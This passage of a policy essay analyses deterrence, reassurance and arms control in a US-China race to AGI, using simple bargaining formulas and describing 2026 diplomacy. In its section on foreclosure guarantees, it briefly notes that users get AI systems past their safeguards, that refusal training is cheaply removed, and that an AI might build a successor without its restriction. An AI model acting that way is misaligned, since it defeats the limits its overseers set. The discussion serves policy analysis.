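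All three parts of the comparison favoured acceptance. Britain could tolerate the loss because the United States wanted to dominate its own hemisphere and did not threaten Britain itself. Resistance would have strained Britain's forces, since Canada was hard to defend and Britain needed its ships to face the growing German fleet. It would also have been futile. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, wrote privately in 1902 that Britain had missed its chance to limit American power when it stayed out of the American Civil War about forty years earlier.

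Much of the friendship between Britain and the United States came after Britain's concessions. Their shared language and political traditions, which people often use to explain the peaceful outcome, did help, but the countries had still fought two wars and come close to a third in 1861. If goodwill can come after an agreement, present hostility between Washington and Beijing doesn't rule out a settlement.

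Other differences are harder to overcome. Britain had a more dangerous rival close to home, which made American friendship valuable. China and the United States have no common enemy, unless both come to see uncontrolled AI as one. Britain also gave up peripheral interests, whereas Taiwan is one of China's central interests.

The greatest difference may be speed. Britain made its concessions one at a time over about eight years. After each one, it could see whether the Americans were satisfied or wanted more, and it remained the leading naval power throughout. In the bargaining model, a gradual shift in power is less dangerous than a sudden one of the same size, for much the same reason. If AGI changed the balance in a few months, the laggard would have to accept the whole change at once, without having seen how the leader behaves with that much power.

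A hostile laggard would therefore want benefits it could get early, such as chips already delivered or limits on missile defences that it could check for itself. Promises of later restraint would be worth less. Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign a treaty that benefited only the laggard, but the leader would benefit too if refusing meant a serious risk of attack.

### Allies and middle powers

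Most countries have no prospect of reaching artificial general intelligence first, so they have to decide whose lead they can accept. These countries fall into two groups, those with nuclear weapons and those without.

| State | What protects it | Main weakness | Likely course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and South Korea | A patron's promise; supplies that the AI industry needs | The patron may not risk nuclear war for them | Stay with the patron and seek access to its AI |
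| Britain and France | Their own weapons; alliances | Small forces, mostly or entirely at sea | Stay aligned and modernise their forces |
| India | Its own weapons; its size | Little frontier AI; a stronger nuclear neighbour | Buy from several suppliers and avoid a final choice |
| Russia | Very large nuclear forces | Little frontier AI; a small economy | Rely on its weapons, copy, and perhaps sabotage |

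If the United States came second to China, its allies would probably lose more than it would. Goldstein and Salib's argument implies that a nuclear state can credibly threaten nuclear war to defend itself but has trouble doing so to defend others. Once AGI had strengthened China's conventional forces, the American guarantee to Japan would depend more on a nuclear threat that Japan might doubt. The United States could then accept a Chinese lead that its allies found intolerable.

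Those allies might conclude from Fearon that if nuclear weapons are what make second place survivable, a country without them has a new reason to want them. Fearon also worries that AGI could make such weapons easier to obtain.

A less demanding option is to join the likely winner before the race is over, while it still needs what its allies make. States that join later will have to accept whatever terms the winner offers. But a country that commits early may pick the loser. If it has already cut ties with the eventual winner, it may prefer to help slow the winner down rather than try to repair relations.

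### Russia

Russia is the hardest case, because it has enough nuclear weapons to destroy any country and little chance of building frontier AI. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader, since it cannot otherwise compete. It would also have less to lose from retaliation in kind, because it has no leading AI programme to attack.

Russia would also gain less than China from setting back the American programme. China can hope to overtake the United States while the Americans rebuild, but Russia would mainly gain time. If the setback lasted six months, China might take the lead, and Russia would still be behind. To avoid being outclassed, Russia would have to hold back both countries repeatedly, at the risk of making an enemy of China, the only one of the two that is friendly to it.

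Russia has better reasons than most states to trust its nuclear deterrent for now. Its forces include submarines that can stay in protected waters near home and launchers that move by road. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Russia can also learn from any AI model that Chinese or American companies release for download.

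Russia depends on its nuclear forces more than any other great power. If China lost some confidence in its arsenal, it would still have the world's second-largest economy. For Russia, a credible report that AI could find its submarines and launchers would threaten almost everything that makes other countries take it seriously. Russia might accept third place in AI for decades, then react more violently than China to a breakthrough in detection.

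## What would make an attack less tempting?

By the earlier comparison, a state that is behind should accept second place if qL is less than C, where q is the chance that resisting would work, L is the loss from coming second, and C is the cost of resisting. A leading state that fears an attack can try to change any of the three. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the leading state's options into protecting its AI programme, threatening to retaliate and reassuring the rival. Protection lowers q, a threat of retaliation raises C, and reassurance lowers L.

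Suppose a rival expects to lose 40 units by coming second. If it attacks, it would lose 8 units but have a 25 percent chance of preventing the loss of 40. On average, the attack would prevent a loss of 10 units, which is more than 8, so the rival has reason to go ahead.

| What the leader does | q | L | C | Expected saving (qL) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 40 | 8 | 10 | Attack |
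| Protects its programme | 15% | 40 | 8 | 6 | No attack |
| Threatens to retaliate | 25% | 40 | 12 | 10 | No attack |
| Reassures the rival | 25% | 30 | 8 | 7.5 | No attack |
| Does a little of each | 22.5% | 36 | 8.8 | 8.1 | No attack |

In the last row, the leader changes each figure by only 10 percent. Mueller thinks combining the approaches is sensible, but a measure that improves one figure can make another worse.

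### Protecting the programme

The leader can make an attack less likely to succeed by intercepting it, hiding the targets, hardening them, or building enough spare capacity that no single loss matters much. Mueller suggests that allies could hold some of the spare capacity. Hardening a data centre against missiles takes different measures from protecting an engineer whom a foreign service might bribe or kill.

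Most of this costs money in advance, whether or not anyone would have attacked. It may also achieve little if some weak points remain, because the attacker can target those. Protection is least effective against attacks that cost the attacker little. With L at 40, an air strike that costs the attacker 20 is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50 percent, while a cyber operation that costs 1 needs only a chance above 2.5 percent. Defences that cut the chance of success from 60 to 10 percent in both cases would deter the air strike but not the cyber operation.

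Frelinger and Mueller propose a national strategy called AGI Rideout, which centres on protection and aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. The United States would make its AI industry resilient, so that an attack would achieve little, and would develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike gave both superpowers less reason to launch one. The countermeasures could also restrain Washington, which would have less reason to attack China's programme if it expected to cope with a Chinese breakthrough.

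An anonymous blog critique, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), says the strategy calls for a new intelligence centre to monitor foreign AI and a new agency to speed up countermeasures. It argues that the strategy contradicts itself by doubting that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI while relying on an intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. A reasonable answer is that a state has to build and test a weapon, which outsiders are more likely to notice than a change inside a model. The critique's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a state could withstand the first shocks and still fall too far behind to recover.

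Cost is another difficulty, since companies may think that spending on resilience slows their progress. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) instead treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy. Some protection pays for itself, because a laboratory with good backups loses less time to power failures and ordinary criminals as well as to foreign saboteurs.

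Mazarr's broader plan, Resilient Equilibrium, centres on resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, whereas MAIM, the proposed system of deterrence by sabotage, relies on threats to do so. Washington would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. It would prepare the whole of society for disruption through stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery and practice in working with damaged systems. Washington would keep many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

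This plan suits the future Mazarr expects, in which AI advances in many small steps and causes a series of separate emergencies. The same preparations would help against a terrorist, a malfunctioning AI or a foreign government, but they would help less if one state suddenly gained an overwhelming advantage. The plan could also work against itself, because if both countries invest heavily to avoid falling behind, each will see the other racing. A promise not to attack is easy to make and would do little to calm them.

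### Threatening to retaliate

Retaliation can look cheaper than protection because the United States already pays for armed forces that could fight China. Mueller thinks its nuclear and conventional forces do much to discourage a large attack on its AI industry, and that China's forces do much the same for China's industry. However, neither country would use nuclear weapons below some level of violence, and nobody can be sure in advance what that level is.

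A threat against smaller attacks is harder to make believable. The leading state can announce a red line, but a rival may then go right up to it, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept the rival further away. Political leaders also dislike rigid commitments and have often failed to keep them. Mueller also lists the option of putting likely targets near civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead recommend remote data centres, where an attack would kill few people. Their advice would save lives if deterrence failed, but it would also make an attack look safer to a rival.

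Some threats are believable because carrying them out would be in the leading state's interest anyway. After an attack, for example, it might want to expel suspected spies and stop selling chips to the attacker even if it had never threatened to.

The attacker also has to expect that the leader will identify it. The punishment it should expect is

a × r × P

where a is the chance that the leader identifies the attacker, r is the chance that it then retaliates, and P is the harm that retaliation would do. Return to the cyber operation that costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of preventing a loss of 40. It saves 4 on average. If a is 30 percent, r is 40 percent and P is 20, the expected punishment is 2.4. The total cost is then 3.4, and the operation is still worthwhile. If better detection raised a to 60 percent, the total would rise to 5.8 and the rival would do better to hold back.

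Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks plainly desirable, and it threatens only those who attack. It also makes a promise like Mazarr's more meaningful, since a state would lose little by breaking such a promise if it could do so secretly. But tracing deters a rival only if the rival knows the leader can do it, and proving this may reveal how the tracing works.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

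Reassurance is meant to make the rival less afraid of coming second. Patell and Guest argue that promising not to threaten other countries' survival would serve American interests, because even a war the United States was likely to win would be extremely damaging. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to maximize its chance of winning a nuclear war.

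A promise made before a large shift in power may not hold after it. One of two reasons Patell and Guest describe is the power shift problem, which is that whatever restrains the United States now might no longer do so. A government that needs allies and trade today might need neither once it had a decisive advantage, and a penalty that looks enormous today might look trivial if AI had made the country many times richer.

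The type shift problem is that the government itself may change. An election could bring in more aggressive leaders, or the same leaders could grow more ambitious as domination came within reach. Let p be the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive before it has the advantage, c the cost to the rival of fighting now, and V the rival's loss if the leader dominates it. The rival will hold back only if

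p ≤ c/V

If c is 20 and V is 100, the rival can tolerate a 20 percent chance that the government turns aggressive. If the chance of that is 5 percent each year, it reaches about 19 percent over four years and 23 percent over five. A promise could therefore be enough to prevent an attack if it has to last four years, but not if it has to last five.

### Paying to be believed

The leader could support its promise with a costly signal, an action whose expense affects what others believe or what the leader later wants to do. Patell and Guest compare four kinds.

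| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money already spent on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Installment cost | Later, once or repeatedly | No | A fixed annual budget for the same work |
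| Reducible cost | Now, with some or all of it recoverable | Yes, it recovers the money by showing restraint | A deposit held by a third party |

Public pledges constrain a government because breaking them damages its reputation. To stop a government from seeking domination, that damage must be at least as large as the gain. If an aggressive government valued domination at 100 and its reputation at 30, the pledge would not stop it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments might want to punish the United States but lack the means.

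Sunk costs work even less well. Suppose the leader would lose 20 if the rival attacked. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the attack. An aggressive government would accept up to 120, because avoiding the attack also preserves its chance to gain 100 from domination later. An aggressive government will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from it. Installment costs have the same flaw, since the leader incurs them whatever it does.

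A reducible cost is more promising because the leader loses something concrete if it misbehaves. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit held in escrow by an independent third party. In their formal model, a large enough deposit restrains even an aggressive government. The rival usually cannot tell from the deposit which kind of government it faces, because both kinds would pay it to avoid war, unless the aggressive kind would rather fight at once than have an advantage and leave it unused.

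If the leader gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until after that date to attack. A deposit small enough for Congress to accept might also be too small to matter after an AI boom. And a state strong enough to dominate its rival might take the deposit back by force.

Patell and Guest's most interesting answer is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so it would never need to ask for them back. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. By the earlier formula for sabotage, losing 30 percent of its computing power would set the leader back about six months if that power normally doubled every year. That is a substantial penalty during a race but a small one for a state that has already won. The chips would also be exposed to other attackers, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's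 Gulf data centres showed in 2026.

### Making domination impossible

The leader could try to make domination impossible rather than merely unattractive, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might remove certain abilities from their AI, such as designing new weapons, or train it to refuse to use them even when its owner asks.

Nobody knows how to make an AI that reliably refuses to help with weapons. Users often get AI systems to do things that developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A rival would have to check that the systems it knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed, which might require tracking a large part of the leading country's computing power. Even an AI that refused to help with weapons could make scientific discoveries that people later used in them. It might also help build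 a successor without the restriction. Developers could try to make each generation pass the restriction on, but a rule designed to be permanent would be hard to correct if it was a mistake.

The guarantee could also apply to weapons. "Active shields" would fire only in response to an attack, so their owner could not use them to strike first. To reassure anyone, they would have to make up a large part of the owner's arsenal. A simpler version would stop a weapon from working inside certain borders, since a machine can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war. Similarly, American military data centres or weapons could lock or destroy themselves automatically if the United States struck first. But an enemy that could fake the evidence of a first strike could then disarm the United States.

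Patell and Guest also discuss less ambitious steps. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave. Presidents could appoint officials known for restraint, and Congress could gain more control over secret weapons programmes and first strikes. But a bill introduced in 2014, for example, would have required the president to consult Congress only on combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might meet neither condition. Some of these steps could also alarm a rival by suggesting that the United States expected to have frightening new weapons soon.

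### How much reassurance is enough?

All these measures look weak if the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. A less certain rival, like the Chinese planner in the earlier example, needs less reassurance. Let u be the chance the rival sees of the leader gaining such an advantage, and let p now be the chance that the leader would use it to dominate the rival. The rival holds back if

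u × p ≤ c/V

If c/V is 20 percent, a rival that is sure of the leader's advantage will hold back only if it thinks the chance of aggression is no more than 20 percent. If it sees only a 25 percent chance of the advantage, it can hold back even if it thinks aggression is 80 percent likely. If it puts both chances at 50 percent, it estimates the overall danger at 25 percent and attacks, but lowering its estimate of the chance of aggression to 40 percent would be enough to stop it.

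A public pledge, a law and a few years of restrained behaviour might together shift a rival's estimate by that much, although none of them would bind a determined aggressor. These measures are most useful while the outcome of the race is uncertain. As the leader approaches a decisive advantage, u rises and they reassure the rival less.

The leader can also avoid exaggerating what AGI will do. Mueller recommends this to the United States, and it requires less sacrifice than any other measure because it reduces the rival's fear without weakening any defence. But companies influence expectations about AGI more than the government does.

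### When one kind of safety undermines another

A leader might try to reassure its rival by leaving its data centres open to attack. The rival would then know that it could punish aggression, but an early attack would also be easier. Suppose this raised the attack's chance of success in the opening example from 25 to 40 percent. To keep the attack unattractive, the reassurance would have to cut the rival's expected loss by more than half, from 40 to less than 20.

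Mueller adds that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to matter. A few nuclear warheads can do unbearable harm, but damage to a few data centres might merely delay a large AI industry. The American government would also struggle to persuade several private companies to leave themselves exposed.

Other measures can also undermine one another. Forces that can retaliate may also look able to strike first. Sharing technology can make a rival less hostile but improve its weapons, and openness about where and how a programme works can help saboteurs choose targets. Destroying a rival's means of attack can protect the leader, but it is itself a preventive attack and may start the war it was meant to avoid.

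The leader can avoid many of these conflicts by starting with backups, spare computing capacity and better ways to trace attacks, which make an attack less rewarding but add little to the leader's offensive power. This is a good reason to prefer the resilience in Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium to deliberate weakness.

### Agreements made before the gap opens

Two states have more reason to limit what the winner may do while either could still win. Suppose a limit would cost the winner 10 and save the loser 40. A state that thinks its chance of winning is w should accept the limit in advance if

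10w < 40(1 − w)

or if w is below 80 percent. At even odds, both states gain from signing. Once one of them thinks it is 90 percent likely to win, it no longer does. It might still sign to avoid an attack, but the bargain has become a concession.

An early agreement could slow development, share the benefits, or both. A joint limit on the largest training runs would keep the leader ahead while making a sudden leap less likely. Shared access would give the trailing state a reason to keep the peace. Mueller mentions joint development and technology exchange between American and Chinese firms. Even an international project without China might reassure Beijing a little if America's allies seemed likely to moderate America's behaviour.

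Mueller expects rewards for not attacking to work best when they continue over time and depend on good conduct. Access to the leader's AI over the internet meets both conditions, because the leader can withdraw it after an attack. But the leader could also withdraw it after winning the race, so a cautious laggard would prefer chips on its own territory. The leader would rather not provide these, because they would help the laggard build a rival system. A compromise might combine limited chip deliveries with continuing access, so that each side always had something to lose.

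The two states would also have to check each other's compliance. A limit on computing power is easier to check than a limit on what a model can do, but checking computing power would not reveal a breakthrough that came from better methods. Inspectors could look for one in a laboratory's code and experiments, but they would then see the secrets that the leader most wanted to keep.

### A cartel instead of a treaty

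In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this problem puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Because civilian and military AI look so alike and are built into so many systems, adequate inspections would expose too much. A country could admit inspectors to its nuclear power stations without revealing much about its conventional forces, but opening up its main AI models would be riskier. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

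They propose that states limit the confusion instead of the technology. Leading states and companies would form a cartel and agree on ways to make military AI recognisable. Weapons might carry hidden digital markers, use special chips or run on separate networks. Military systems might also have to record their reasoning in a form people could check. Allies that wanted the cartel's military AI would have to follow the same rules.

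Long-range rockets show how policy can separate two uses of the same technology. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, while space launchers stayed above ground. Observers could then tell the two apart much more easily, although neither superpower had made the change for that purpose.

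Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons. Some would hope to sell to governments at higher prices. Others would fear exclusion, as American chemical companies did when they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if left out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also help with enforcement, as customs services do in the scheme that certifies diamonds as free of links to armed conflict.

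The cartel would help keep track of drones and missiles, but it would not address the worst fears about AGI. A marker identifies the systems a state has declared military. It does not show whether the state is secretly using an unmarked civilian model to plan a cyberattack, and it does not slow the research that might produce a decisive advantage.

Vaynman and Volpe also accept that the cartel could survive cheating only if any secret advantage were brief and limited, and if the first state to reach AGI could not gain the power to eliminate its adversaries. A preventive attack would be unlikely under those conditions anyway. The cartel could make a moderately dangerous rivalry safer, but it would be most likely to collapse when the laggard was most frightened.

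### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI but have agreed on little that would limit it. In September they held their first AI dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), while President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two governments would also set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

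The dialogue's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese announcement simply refers to AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The U.S. and Chinese announcements are otherwise almost the same. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither promises restraint.

Trump sounded less worried about AI than Xi did. He has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the US-China summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argues that the two countries need to make a habit of talking before the first crisis.

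The incident channel could still help prevent an attack. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, participants leaned towards harsher action while they did not know whether China was to blame. Through the channel, officials could have asked Beijing for evidence, proposed joint measures and warned it of the precautions they were about to take. A Chinese explanation would not have proved China's innocence, since a guilty government would also deny responsibility.

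Patell and Guest see similar value in regular diplomacy. A government loses nothing by giving private assurances, so its rival has little reason to believe them. Unlike a single promise, repeated meetings can show whether the government's aims are changing. They also let the leading state learn whether its reassurances are working before the rival decides to act.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not say what these would be. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control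 of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

Keeping humans involved in military decisions could reduce the risk that software starts or escalates a war. Each country would find it hard to check the other's compliance, because a person who approves every recommendation without thinking is still involved. Human involvement also would not reassure a government that fears domination, since people could use AGI to dominate a rival while staying in full control of it. Joint guardrails might do more, but the two governments would first have to agree on what they are.

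### Slowing the leader by law

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more specific form of restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). American law would require leading laboratories to assess risks, allow outside tests and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control.

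The waiting period between generations of AI matters most for the risk of attack. A rival's worst fear is that the leader's AI will improve itself so quickly that there is no time to respond. A known delay would split a sudden shift in power into several smaller ones, which the bargaining model suggests are less dangerous. It would also give the two governments time to talk after each large advance.

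The United States could lose its lead by waiting alone. If the best Chinese models are four to seven months behind and Chinese companies do not slow down, two to four such waits could erase that lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have to wait longer for new ones to copy. China could remove much of the remaining objection to waiting by adopting a similar delay that Washington could verify.

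A law would constrain the United States more than a president's promise made in Washington or Shenzhen, because it would be harder to abandon. But Congress could repeal it, and the pressure to do so would be strongest if China appeared to be catching up.
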